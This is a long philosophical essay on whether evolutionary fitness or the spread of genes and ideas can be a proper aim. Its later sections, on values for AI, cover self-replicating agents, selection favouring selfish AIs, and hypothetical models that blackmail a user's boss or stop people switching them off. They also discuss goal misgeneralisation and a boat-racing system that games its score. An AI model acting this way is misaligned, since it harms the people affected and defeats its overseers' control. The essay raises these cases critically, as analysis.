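The writer Kaj Sotala argues that selection targets traits rather than fitness, and that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. He imagines breeding moths to be pale, starting with a hundred whose colour depends on a single gene with a light and a dark version.

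| Moths | Number | Number he lets breed |
|---|---|---|
| Two light versions | 36 | 36 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 |
| Two dark versions | 16 | 8 |

If each moth that breeds passes on a hundred copies, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, so their fitnesses are 45 and 32.5. These numbers show how strongly the breeder favours pale moths, but he was not trying to produce fit moths. If he had preferred dark moths, the dark version would have had the higher fitness, because fitness counts the copies a breeder lets through, whatever he selects for.

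Sotala says the calculation is the same when birds do the selecting. Pale peppered moths were common in England until soot blackened the cities and made dark moths harder for birds to see. When the air became cleaner, pale moths took over again. Saying that selection favoured fitness throughout hides the fact that it favoured opposite colours at different times.

If this is right, someone who wants to be loyal to what selection favoured will end up with a list of traits, such as caring for children and being jealous of rivals. *Concepts of fitness and selection* gives Sotala's reading some support. It argues that, on all four definitions, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, and that the basic theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness. But philosophers haven't agreed on the point. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural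 selection*, Jeler describes two kinds of definition that have coexisted for decades, one that makes differences in fitness essential to selection and one that starts from the causal role of a particular trait.

The comparison with a breeder also leaves out how a colour becomes fit in the wild. A breeder makes a colour fit by choosing it. In the wild, soot makes dark moths harder to see, which helps them survive and breed, and so they become common. The pale moths of one period and the dark moths of another both succeeded at surviving and breeding, so it isn't arbitrary to describe selection in terms of survival and breeding. One could also say that selection favoured a single rule all along, "match the bark", although no moth followed it.

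Sotala's argument is therefore stronger as a warning than as a proof that fitness can't be an aim. A person can aim at a measure of a process, as a runner can aim at a low time. But a person who aims at fitness can't say she is only adopting selection's aim, because selection has no aims and produced both sooty and pale moths.

### Happiness is vague too

Someone who thinks we should aim to spread our genes can fairly reply that other aims are vague too. Nobody can say exactly how much happiness there was in a week, but people who care about happiness still know that they should visit a lonely friend. A couple who want many descendants know that raising five healthy children is better than raising none. Most measures of fitness agree on that, and the couple can know it without studying the theory.

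If A and B in the example of good and bad years were investments, or policies that affected how many happy people there would be, an agent would still have to choose between the higher expected total and the better result in most futures. Anyone whose aim involves quantities and risk faces this choice, so it would be unfair to hold it against fitness alone.

Happiness also raises questions about totals and averages, such as whether it is better to have ten billion fairly happy people or five billion very happy ones. People disagree, but they can think about the lives in question and about why happiness mattered to them. The woman who wants descendants may be able to do the same. If she pictures a crowded house at Christmas, she wants children and grandchildren she will meet. If she pictures someone with her surname in three hundred years, she wants a line that lasts. Either wish is definite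 enough to act on.

The reply is much weaker for someone who had no such wish and adopted fitness as her aim because selection produced her. She can't choose the measure that fits what she cares about, because she was relying on fitness to determine what she should care about. If she decides that the doctor should sell the cure because the neighbours' children matter, she is relying on her concern for those children instead of on fitness. She could arbitrarily pick a precise measure, such as the expected number of her great-grandchildren, but selection gives her no reason to prefer it to the number of her grandchildren.

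Vagueness is also a bigger problem for fitness as an aim because precision was part of its appeal. The forum poster who proposed it as a final value wanted one goal that could settle how to divide time between work and family. Fitness can't do that until somebody decides whose copies count, when to count them and how to treat risk.

### Counting ideas

Someone who aims to spread memes has to make all these choices and also decide what to count, because memes have no agreed unit. The choice of unit can change which option is better. A parent doesn't have this problem, because her child inherits half of her genome however geneticists divide it into genes.

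Suppose our author can either give a popular talk or teach a long course. The talk would persuade 500 people to keep a diary, one of her twelve principles for living well. The course would persuade only 60 people, but they would adopt all twelve. If each principle is a meme, the talk produces 500 copies and the course produces 720. If the only memes are the diary rule and her whole system, the talk still produces 500 copies, but the course produces only 120, 60 of each. Which one she should choose therefore depends on how we count memes.

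Dawkins proposes treating components as separate memes when people can believe one without the other, which seems to favour 720. But the same test would let her divide the diary rule into "write every day" and "write about yourself", since people can do either without the other. She could count as many memes as she liked by dividing her principles finely enough, without changing anybody's mind.

She could avoid the problem of units by counting people instead, but then she would have to decide how much of her outlook a person must hold, and for how long. Fifty million people may remember a summer hit for three months, while 200,000 people may each remember a hymn for sixty years. The hit reaches 250 times as many people, but adding up the years gives 12.5 million person-years for the hit and 12 million for the hymn. If people remember the hit for only two months, the hymn comes out ahead,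 and neither total settles which of the two a composer would rather have written.

Our author can make her aim more definite by deciding what matters to her. If the diary is a minor tip and the other principles are her life's work, she should teach the course, and she can see that without a unit to count in. She might even weight each principle and add up the results. But the weights would depend on which of her ideas she thinks are worth having, so she would need to know what she valued before she could count.

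## Do people want their genes or ideas to spread?

Our author could choose between the talk and the course once she knew what mattered to her. On one well-known view, what matters to her also determines whether fitness gives her any reason to act. The philosopher Bernard Williams (not George Williams, the biologist who called nature immoral) argued in 1979 that a person has a reason to do something only if they could reason soundly from what already motivates them to a decision to do it. He counted desires, loyalties, emotional reactions and long-term projects as motivations.

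Williams accepted that people can be wrong about their reasons. A man who wants a gin and tonic, and thinks the petrol in front of him is gin, has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. So to find a person's reasons, we have to ask what they would want if they had the facts right and thought clearly, not just what they want at the moment.

Another of Williams's examples comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family tells him that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, so Williams thinks he has no such reason. The argument that you should have children because all your ancestors did is very similar to the family's.

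Other philosophers believe that some reasons hold whatever a person wants. If a man is cruel to his wife and no amount of reflection would make him care, they say he still has a reason to stop, which is that he is hurting her. Williams would call him cruel but deny that he has a reason to stop, and many people find that hard to accept. Someone who disagrees with Williams could claim that everyone has a reason to spread their genes, whether or not they want to. But they would need an argument for that particular reason, and the facts about selection don't supply one.

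If Williams is right, whether fitness gives someone a reason to act is largely a factual question, and the answer may differ from person to person.

### Soares's three offers

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), the AI researcher Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, argues that people don't aim at inclusive fitness. He uses thought experiments about people to draw a lesson about AI.

In the first, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that does better what the enjoyment evolved to do, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. In case potential partners would find you dull, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to make up for it. A person who wanted above all to spread their genes would accept. Soares wouldn't, and he doubts that people who refuse are working out how many descendants they would lose.

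In the second, he asks whether you would mind if your children gave up their DNA and lived on in computers. He expects that most parents would still love them, which suggests that parents care about their children and not about their children's genomes.

In the third case, you die now, and your atoms go into a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. Few offers would be better for someone who wanted only to spread their genes, but most people would presumably be horrified.

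The third offer is the most dramatic, but people may refuse it simply because they don't want to die. Soares partly addresses this by saying he would happily make way for a machine that pursued what he would want on full reflection, but he admits he would expect such a machine to bring him back. A cleaner test would give a dying woman a choice between a machine that copied her genes and one that looked after the people and causes she loved. Few women seem likely to choose the first.

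A commenter objects to the second offer, arguing that fitness needn't involve DNA. The history of selection fits "copy this pattern in any material" as well as "copy these genes", so parents who accept silicon children might still be spreading their pattern. This is a fair point about the definition, but a parent who cared about copying the pattern would be delighted if the computer ran a million duplicates of her daughter, and most mothers would probably be appalled.

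Not everyone gives the answers Soares expects. One father replied that he obviously cares whether his children have genomes. He said he would also consider giving up the enjoyment of everything he sees for ten more children with his wife, as long as the couple had enough money to give the children a good start. If he means it, on Williams's view he has a reason that Soares lacks, and neither of them is mistaken.

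### A mother who thought she was an exception

Shoshannah Tekofsky argued in *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers* that some people aim for evolutionary fitness. She knew people, most of them women, who made every major decision with the number and quality of their children in mind. For example, they chose partners for health and parenting ability, and gave up careers that would have left no time for a family.

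She thinks people refuse the first offer because it involves brain surgery and because enjoying beautiful things helps them regulate their moods. She suggests gentler versions. In one, a pill makes you crave exactly the foods your body needs. In another, a genie has found you the perfect partner, who will die in convulsions if exposed to fine art. She expects most single people would want to meet this partner.

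People probably would take the food pill or give up art for the perfect partner, but these choices don't show that they want to spread their genes. One commenter said he would take the pill because he was trying to lose weight, and that the chance of having more children had never crossed his mind. Someone who gives up art for the perfect partner may just want to be loved.

Tekofsky's own answers to the other two offers were mixed. She wouldn't mind her children moving to silicon if the line of descent continued, but she would refuse to die for the machine, which led her to call herself a mediocre optimiser.

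Her most interesting argument was that parents who have two children instead of five may end up with more descendants, because they can give each child more. In the comments on Soares's post, Rob Bensinger asked whether this was true, given that richer countries have lower birth rates. He suggested that the way to have the most descendants might be to raise many poor children with few options. If so, he said, people who really aimed at fitness would at least be tempted by this plan, and it would be odd for them to find it revolting.

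Tekofsky partly conceded the point. She replied that parents might be overestimating how much quality increases fitness. That would make them bad at pursuing fitness, but it wouldn't show that they weren't pursuing it. She later withdrew the essay's main claim, explaining that she had used "optimizer" in its everyday sense, in which a student can optimise for grades and still spend one evening a week with her boyfriend.

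### Small families in Uppsala

With good enough records, researchers can check whether people who have small families end up with more descendants in later generations. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) used Swedish registers to follow 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They counted each person's registered descendants up to the end of 2009, by which time some had great-great-grandchildren.

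Many of those descendants were still young, so counting heads wasn't enough. For each living descendant *i*, the researchers estimated how many more children that person would have, *vᵢ*, from their age, sex and existing children, assuming that Swedish birth and death rates stayed as they were in 2009. They then multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, *rᵢ*, and added up the results:

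estimated fitness = Σ rᵢvᵢ

A granddaughter expected to have 1.6 more children would add 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. A grandson expected to have no more children would add nothing himself, though his existing children would count separately.

Small families did bring advantages. People from families of seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than people from families of one or two, after adjustment for their parents' social position and other circumstances. They were also less likely to go to university and earned less. The gap shrank over the generations but was still visible among the great-grandchildren of the parents who had chosen the family size. It was widest in families that were already well off.

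None of this led to more descendants. Estimated fitness was strongly correlated with the number of children (0.84), and rose in a nearly straight line across the whole range, for rich and poor backgrounds alike. If quality made up for quantity, fitness would have been highest among people with a moderate number of children. People had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximized their estimated fitness. Those who grew up in the largest families even had slightly higher estimated fitness than those from the smallest.

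Goodman and colleagues point out that they studied one generation in one part of a country with an unusually strong welfare state, and had no genetic data. They also couldn't assign family sizes at random. Healthy, energetic people may have had more children and passed their energy on, in which case having a large family would lead to fewer later descendants for other people than the study suggests. Even so, it is hard to find any support in the study for the idea that parents who stop at two children will have more descendants in the long run.

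In *Human Genealogy Reveals a Selective Advantage to Moderate Fecundity*, Galor and Klemp (2019) found a different pattern in the family trees they reconstructed for nearly half a million people in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. According to the University of Copenhagen's summary of the study, they judged couples' fecundity (their biological capacity to have children) by how soon after the wedding they conceived. The couples who conceived fastest had the most children, but couples with moderate fecundity had more descendants after several generations. In *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland*, Lynch (2016) found a similar drawback to large families in two centuries of Icelandic records, where each additional sibling shortened a person's life on average.

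The studies measure different things, but both may well be right about their own times. When many children died young, parents who had fewer children could keep more of them alive. In twentieth-century Sweden nearly all children survived, so the extra attention and money went into education, which didn't lead to more grandchildren. Goodman and colleagues discuss a suggestion by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan that fits this well. He thinks people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these once led to more surviving children, and that they still do so even though the connection has gone.

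Suppose a Swedish mother stopped at two children because she wanted as many great-grandchildren as possible. Her aim gave her a reason to have more children, but like the man with the petrol, she didn't know it. Now suppose another mother stopped at two because she wanted both children to go to university. Learning about the study wouldn't make her regret her choice. I suspect most parents are much closer to the second mother, as Kaplan's suggestion implies, but we can't distinguish the two from birth registers.

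### Eight billion people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Jacob Cannell (2023) argues that focusing on individual choices overlooks how successful humans have been as a species. Measured by copies of their genes, he says, humans have outdone a typical great ape species by a factor of more than ten thousand. He adds that if intelligence had turned humans away from reproduction, we should expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that lost interest in having children and died out.

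Population growth doesn't show that people want to spread their genes, though, because it can have causes other than people's aims. One commenter who defended Cannell proposed total body mass as a measure of success, and noted that cattle do even better than humans on it. Cattle are numerous because people like beef and milk, not because cattle want to spread their genes.

Humans may likewise have become numerous by pursuing other goals. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, TekhneMakre argues against Cannell that people developed technology for all sorts of reasons and became powerful, and that more copies of human DNA were a side effect. To find out what people want, we should look at what they do once they have the power to choose.

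As people have gained that power, they have had fewer children. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that the world average was about 2.25 births per woman, down from about five in the 1960s. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of the world's people live in countries below that level. The world's population grew so much mainly because fewer children died, and it is still growing partly because earlier generations were large.

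Birth rates understate how many children people want. The United Nations Population Fund surveyed 14 countries for a report it published in 2025, and about three in ten respondents over fifty had had fewer children than they wanted. Many people blamed money. But wanting three children and having two is very different from wanting as many as possible. A person who had the family she wanted would normally stop there, while someone aiming to spread her genes would have no number at which to stop.

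### Sperm, eggs and surrogates

Most men never donate sperm, although it seems an easy way to have more children and the banks even pay for it.

A commenter who had looked into donation warned that it isn't so easy. He reported that banks accept between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants, and that customers pass over many of the accepted donors. Donors also have to come in regularly and abstain from sex beforehand, which can make it harder to find a partner. These are good reasons for a man not to count on becoming a father this way, but they don't explain why so few men apply. If a bank accepted one applicant in twenty and each accepted donor fathered ten children, applicants would father half a child each on average, and applying would involve only an afternoon and some embarrassment.

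Ben Pace suggested an equivalent for women in the same discussion: a woman could store her eggs and pay other women to carry the babies. He thought many women could have fifty to a hundred children this way. Tekofsky answered that society would condemn anyone who tried, and that the children might be shunned too. That is probably true of a hundred children, but people may not notice eight, yet rich women who could afford eight surrogates rarely seem to want to do this.

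Even the fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm were less intent on spreading their genes than they look. Another commenter observed that none of the doctors he had read about seemed to have spent any money on having more children, though they could have hired a dozen surrogates with their savings. They seem to have taken a free opportunity, which suggests that they wanted children, or a secret thrill, but not enough to give up a comfortable life.

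A few people may want their genes to spread. Some men repeatedly donate sperm for little or no pay, and some have broken the law to do it. TekhneMakre accepts that such men probably count as examples, along with women who freely choose to have a dozen children. Their motive could be something else, such as enjoying a house full of children or wanting to help infertile couples, but it would be rash to insist that nobody wants to spread their genes for its own sake.

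### Will more people come to want it?

Tekofsky expects people like this to become the majority. Like Bostrom, she thinks contraception causes selection to favour a direct desire for children, but she expects the change within a few generations. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* makes a similar prediction using genetic models. In these models, genes associated with higher fertility spread even if they account for little of the variation between people. The paper presented a then-recent rise in birth rates in rich countries as the start of a recovery to above replacement level. Birth rates in those countries have since fallen, but a decade or so is far too short to refute a claim about selection.

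By contrast, the 2026 article *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* argues that couples now choose their family size mainly on economic grounds, and that effective birth control has reduced the heritability of fertility to near zero. If so, there are almost no genetic differences for selection to act on, and a preference for large families would have to spread through upbringing. Twin studies have often found higher heritability, so Tekofsky may still be right in the long run.

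Even if she is right, that gives nobody alive today a reason to have more children, just as learning that his great-grandchildren would love the army wouldn't give Owen Wingrave a reason to enlist.

### Wanting to leave something behind

Many people who don't care how many descendants they have still hope that something of theirs will continue. Tekofsky writes that during her first pregnancy she began to feel part of an organism stretching across generations, and her own survival came to seem less important than the family line's.

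A commenter doubted that this was a concern with inclusive fitness. If it had been, she would have felt the same kind of concern for her relatives before she was pregnant, in proportion to how closely related they were. She would have cared about each first cousin, for example, a quarter as much as she later cared about her child. But the feeling came with the baby, so it looks much more like a mother's love than the result of a calculation.

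Tekofsky also said she doesn't care equally about everything she might pass on. She identifies with a "strain" or bloodline but doesn't count her mediocre eyesight as part of it. A gene for bad eyesight is as much hers as any other, so leaving it out means choosing what deserves to continue.

Other parents care most about passing on a way of life. One commenter thought that men avoid sperm banks because parents want to bring up their children themselves and don't trust strangers to do it well. If that is right, a man who avoids sperm banks still cares about his legacy, but he wants it to include his habits and beliefs. He also cares which children receive them, since he could reach far more children by becoming a teacher.

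There is less evidence about ideas than about genes, partly because no country records whose ideas a person holds, but some experiments bear on the wish to be remembered. In 2015 the psychologists Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber asked people to write a short essay about how they wanted future generations to remember them, and found that they then gave more to an environmental charity than people who hadn't written one. A single experiment like this is weak evidence, but the result makes sense if people who think about their legacy want to have done some good, since giving to an environmental charity is a poor way to spread their opinions.

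### Reading aims from behaviour

Alex Flint, another AI researcher, says in a reply to Soares that we can explain behaviour by values so freely that almost any value can be made to fit. This should worry people on both sides. If a man buys his wife flowers, he may love her, want more children, or be maintaining a useful alliance with her family. If he forgets the flowers, someone who insists that he wants to spread his genes can say he is saving the money for the children.

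Asking people doesn't fully solve the problem. One commenter argued that a person built to pursue fitness might be expected to deny it, perhaps even to herself, because admitting it would put off partners and friends. Alexander, who thought that selection favoured self-deception, would have agreed. But no answer could count against this theory. If a woman is a gene-spreader when she accepts Soares's offers, and a gene-spreader hiding it when she refuses them, then we learn nothing about her from her answer.

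People's behaviour still shows that most of them aren't doing everything they can to spread their genes. But it doesn't show how much they care about having descendants, because someone who cares a little can act the same as someone who cares a lot but has a tight budget. Two couples may each stop at one child, one because they like their life as it is and the other because they can't afford a second bedroom. If rents fell by half, we might see the difference, because the second couple could then afford the room for another child.

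Behaviour also doesn't show what people would want after thinking it over. A woman who has always assumed she doesn't want children might look after her sister's baby for a month and find that she does. Another who has always planned on having four might realise that she was trying to please her mother. Williams's view gives weight to these discoveries because they come from reasoning and experience that start with what each woman already cares about, and it doesn't settle in advance what she will end up wanting.

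Flint adds that people can change themselves to fit a mistaken picture of what they want. He describes people who begin adult life wrongly believing that they ultimately value money, and who by old age behave more and more as if they did. The same thing could happen to a young man who reads that he is a machine for copying genes. He might arrange his life around having descendants and come to care about their number. He would then have a new motive, and Williams would have to take it seriously. But if he adopted it only because he thought he had wanted it all along, he has made the same kind of mistake as the man who thought petrol was gin, and he might be glad to be told.

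## Replication and the values given to artificial agents

Engineers have at least some influence over what an artificial agent will pursue, whereas nobody chose what natural selection would make people want. Value specification means deciding which goals or standards an artificial agent should have and stating them so that it acts on them. Someone who thinks that living things should aim to copy themselves might expect a well-made machine to do the same. The few writers who have considered building machines with that aim mostly advise against it.

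### An agent that aims to reproduce

In *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (2015), J. H. van Hateren asks how a computer's symbols could mean something to the computer itself, not just to the people who read its output. He thinks words mean something to us because of how our ancestors evolved, so an artificial agent might have to reproduce before its symbols could have meaning in the same way.

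In van Hateren's theory, an organism's true fitness is its expected rate of reproduction in its present circumstances. It also has a rough internal estimate of that rate, spread through its body rather than stored anywhere as a number. The lower this estimate, the more its behaviour varies at random, which gives it a chance of hitting on something better. A starving animal might wander off in any direction. Most directions are useless, but staying put would kill it. Organisms whose estimates had nothing to do with their real prospects would probably have died out, so van Hateren concludes that the estimate is *about* those prospects. An inner signal for danger, for example, gets its meaning from its role in the estimate.

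The overall goal of an agent built like this is a high estimate of its own fitness, and everything else it pursues is a sub-goal. In evolutionary robotics, the experimenter normally decides which robots to copy. If she copies the ones that cross the floor fastest, she gets faster robots. But if the robots reproduce by themselves and aim to reproduce quickly, moving fast is useful to them only while it leads to more robots. Van Hateren says that such agents could abandon any sub-goal and switch to new, unpredictable ones when that served their reproduction better.

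Suppose a hospital has 999 robots that deliver medicine and build just enough copies of themselves to replace the ones that wear out. A copying error produces one more robot, which skips some deliveries to build extra copies of itself, so its line grows by 20 per cent a month. After 38 months the line has about 1,020 robots and outnumbers the others, although nobody told these robots to neglect the patients. If the hospital had chosen which robots to copy by counting their deliveries, the line would have ended with the first one.

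Engineers might try to replace fitness with an assigned goal, such as delivering medicine. Van Hateren doubts that this would last, because the goal is part of the agent and can change as the agent learns and evolves. If the agents reproduce on their own, versions whose goal has shifted towards reproduction will leave more copies. He expects the assigned goal to turn into reproduction "gradually, but inevitably", unless engineers can isolate it from change, and he isn't sure they can. He thinks the shift would be faster in intelligent agents, because intelligence requires the ability to change sub-goals constantly.

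He also expects such agents to multiply exponentially on occasion, which he calls a plague, and to compete with people for resources. He therefore sees compelling reasons not to build such agents, even though this leaves his problem about meaning unsolved. His advice doesn't depend on his theory of meaning, since the hospital's robots could crowd out the others without understanding anything.

### Selection by customers

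AI systems might come to behave selfishly even if nobody gave them the goal of reproducing. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that selection needs only variation, some resemblance between one version and the next, and differences in how widely versions spread. AI systems don't have to copy themselves to meet these conditions, because people copy them. They meet the conditions if companies use different systems, base new systems on old ones and drop those that do badly.

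He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the system intends. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever an undetected crime is profitable, and other companies may copy it. If one system is easy to switch off and another is built into a company's daily business, the second is more likely to be running in five years.

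This definition of selfishness is very broad. Hendrycks says that a system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly without intending to, and by that standard the power loom was selfish too. Competition will plausibly spread machines like looms, but that doesn't show that it will spread machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. His examples about crime and off-switches are more worrying, and how far they apply depends on whether customers and regulators can tell a useful system from one that only seems useful. A company will probably keep an honest AI accountant if it checks the figures, but it may keep a flattering one if it reads only the summary.

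Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms that led animals to help one another would protect people from AI systems. Hamilton's rule gives AI systems no reason to help us, because they aren't our relatives. He remarks that we are much more closely related to cows, and wouldn't want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. Returning favours makes sense only while each side has something to offer, and people may eventually have little that AI systems need. He would therefore counteract selection by giving AI systems carefully designed objectives and internal constraints, and by using institutions to control them. He thinks all of these measures have flaws, but that several together would be safer than any one alone.

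### Do language models have drives of their own?

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that these models have no drives of their own. Organisms have drives because they must constantly produce and repair their own parts or die. Natural selection has given them internal substitutes for selection. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.

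A language model does nothing to maintain itself. If the electricity failed, Heylighen says, the model would stop, and data centre staff would have to restore the power. Its goals come from its users, and companies keep the models that users find helpful. He therefore expects language models to be submissive rather than domineering. He sees a danger that they will flatter people and confirm their delusions.

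Heylighen and Hendrycks agree that AI systems spread by satisfying the people who use them, but they disagree about whether that makes the systems safe. Heylighen is too quick to dismiss the danger. His argument rests mainly on how people make language models, so evidence about how the models behave could count against it. One of his own examples also shows that a system can be dangerous without any drives. He imagines a model that tries to save its user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. The model isn't pursuing any interest of its own, but it could still harm the boss. A model with instructions to finish a long task might likewise prevent people from switching it off, because it couldn't finish the task if they did.

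Heylighen thinks training can prevent obvious wrongs such as blackmail. He also has a more general reply, which is that no agent could work out everything that might help or hinder its goal. He estimates that a game of chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, allows

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess, so an agent that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would never finish listing the termites and meteorites. Language models avoid this problem by going straight to steps that seem plausible in the light of what people have written, and people's values influence which steps seem plausible.

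Heylighen's argument is a good one against an agent that plans for everything, but an agent can notice an obstacle without listing every possible one. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. The idea that someone might switch a machine off is also familiar from science fiction. Heylighen also assumes that a model will mostly learn decent behaviour from the texts it is trained on. That may be right on the whole, but novels also contain many murder plots.

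Heylighen's reassurance doesn't extend to agents that people select for their ability to grow and reproduce independently. He thinks these could evolve values that conflict with ours and might compete with us for electricity. He advises against giving agents any power to replicate. If an agent's copies varied, selection could favour the versions that spread best, as with a computer virus, though intelligent agents would be more dangerous.

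A test showing that a system can copy itself doesn't show that it is inclined to. A computer virus copies itself without wanting to, and a language model might be able to copy its files to another machine but do so only when a user asked. Conversely, a model might aim to be copied but have no access to another machine.

However, an agent that is able to copy itself can be dangerous even if it has no wish to. Suppose 100,000 copies of an agent are running, none of which wants to reproduce, and an error causes one in 10,000 to make an extra copy of itself. That adds only ten copies, but if they inherit the error and repeat it, their number will double each time.

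### What the human case predicts

Some AI researchers use human evolution as evidence about what training does. Selection for fitness produced people who use contraception, so training a system towards one target may produce a system that pursues another. Soares drew a similar lesson from his thought experiments about people who wouldn't trade what they love for more copies of their genes.

During training, engineers make behavior that earned a high score more likely to recur. Heylighen compares this to selection, because successful responses become more common and unsuccessful ones become rarer. Suppose engineers train a cleaning robot in offices where all the litter is white paper. The robot picks up every piece and gets a perfect score. It may have learned to remove litter or to remove white paper, and the engineers can't tell which from the score. If it learned to remove white paper,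 then in a hospital it might leave a used syringe on the floor and throw away the patients' charts.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system competently pursues the right goal in training but a wrong one afterwards. People's taste for sugar, which served our ancestors better than it serves us, is a similar case. The philosophers Michael Dale and Bradford Saad discuss the problem in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024).

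A system can also go wrong because its designers chose a bad score. Hendrycks describes an AI system trained to maximise its points in a boat-racing game. It got points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored more than systems that followed the course. Unlike the cleaning robot, it did exactly what its training rewarded. The human case supports the worry about the robot more than this one, because most people aren't trying to maximise their fitness.

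One objection is that selection never had fitness as its target. Sotala illustrates this with his moth breeder, and van Hateren also says that the process has no explicit goals built in. If they are right, a couple on the pill haven't missed any target of selection, so it is misleading to say that selection tried to make humans want fitness and failed.

However, the prediction doesn't depend on there being a target. Whatever we call fitness, the human case shows that a process can keep what does well by some measure without producing creatures that care about the measure. Training is also such a process, because the procedure that adjusts the robot only applies the score. The engineers do have a target, which selection never had, so they will have reason for regret if the robot learns the wrong lesson.

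The human case is weak evidence about how often this will happen, because it is only one case and selection couldn't act on how our ancestors would behave with contraceptives before they had them. Engineers can put white charts and coloured litter in the same room, see what the robot does and train it again. Language models also learn from text in which people describe what they value, whereas our ancestors had no description of fitness to learn from. Cannell counts the growth of the human population as a success for selection, and is therefore more hopeful about AI. Human history shows that a process can produce agents whose goals differ from what it rewards, but only tests on actual AI systems can show how large the difference is in those systems.

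### What a made agent owes its maker

Predicting what training will produce doesn't establish what the resulting agent ought to do. People owe evolution nothing, partly because there is nobody to owe. An artificial agent can't use that argument, because its makers had a purpose for it. But the humans in Nagel's example were bred for food, and their makers' purpose gave them no reason to be eaten.

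Suppose a company trains an agent to sort hospital patients by urgency, and the agent learns to sort them by age instead. It ought to sort them by urgency, if "ought" applies to it at all, because some of the younger patients are very ill. That reason doesn't depend on what the company wanted. If the company had trained it to overcharge confused patients and it had learned to bill them fairly, hardly anyone would think it ought to overcharge them because the company wanted it to.

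A company that makes an agent can still have good reasons to keep control of it. The company has to answer for what the agent does, and it is sensible for people to be able to correct the agent until they know whether its judgement is sound. These reasons come from responsibility and the risk of harm, and the fact that the company made the agent adds little to them.

In a note, Dale and Saad mention but set aside the idea that if some AI systems matter morally, their makers may owe them some autonomy in determining their own values. Van Hateren observes that farmers control how their animals reproduce, but he thinks that forcing such control on agents capable of symbolic reasoning would presumably be unethical, and that the agents would resist. Heylighen is less concerned, because he believes that a system with no living body to maintain can't suffer. This disagreement matters when an engineer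 decides how much control over an agent is fair, but she can predict what the agent will do without settling it.

### Are AI systems our heirs?

Hanson argues in his 2023 essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* that future human-level AI systems will be "literally our descendants" rather than rival aliens. He says that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, even very different ones. He concludes that people who want to fight these systems because they are strange are making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

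Tim Tyler, who writes a blog about memetics, thinks Hanson confuses genes with memes. He points out in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) that Hanson defines genes as "whatever parts of you code for your and your descendants' behaviours", which would include memes. AI systems are likely to inherit our memes but not our DNA, unless people make a considerable effort to preserve it. Tyler thinks of a human being as a collection of several lines of inheritance, each with its own generations and descendants. He sees objections to machines replacing humanity as one line's resistance to competition from another. He adds that under Hanson's scheme, the gut bacteria we excrete would count as our descendants.

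Hanson could reply that he chose a broad definition on purpose, as anyone may, and that McCluskey also uses "genes" to include culture. But the definition is a problem when Hanson appeals to instinct. Selection gave parents an instinct to protect their babies because the babies carried their DNA. Our ancestors never encountered machines that carried their ideas, and the parental instinct doesn't show that selection has favoured protecting anything that carries our ideas.

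Tyler's criticism is therefore sound, but even if fighting AI systems were a mistake by evolution's standard, a woman who wanted to protect her grandchildren from them would have no reason to stop. The danger to the children is reason enough, so she does not need to show that her DNA is in danger.

Inheritance through ideas may also be weaker than the phrase "mind children" suggests. Suppose a language model learns from ten million books and our author wrote one of them. If every book counted equally, her share of the model would be one ten-millionth, roughly the share of her genome that a descendant would carry after 23 generations. Books don't count equally, and the model might pass on her best idea intact to millions of people. But if she wants an heir who understands her outlook and cares about it, a former student is a much better candidate.

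Other people welcome AI successors because they think the universe is heading that way. Hendrycks quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who finds it acceptable that humans won't remain "the crown of creation" because we are part of a grander movement towards complexity. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google's co-founder Larry Page sees digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Hendrycks answers that such thinkers seem to confuse evolution with progress, as Spencer did. He adds that uncontrolled evolution could be bad for the AI systems too, since it might trap them in endless arms races. He also argues that even people who want a civilisation spread across the galaxies have little reason to hurry, because they would lose at most a few galaxies for each year of delay but could lose everything through a rushed mistake.

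Hanson also welcomes AI because it might help cure cultural drift. He has become slightly more hopeful about a cure, provided that human-level AI, or computer emulations of human brains, arrive before the present civilisation falls. He seems to hope that markets would select among many competing AI cultures, as they already select among firms, and so restore the variety and competition he thinks human cultures have lost.

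This might produce cultures that last, but readers of his blog objected that an AI culture could be adaptive because it makes money for its owners or spreads well, without doing anything for people. One reader asked why we would want AI cultures to become more adaptive when the obvious adaptation would be to do without us. Someone who wants kindness to animals to survive until 2500 would have to ask whether these cultures would be kind to animals. If markets preserved kindness only where it was profitable, AI could save civilisation while the kindness to animals she cared about was lost.

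### Which human values to specify

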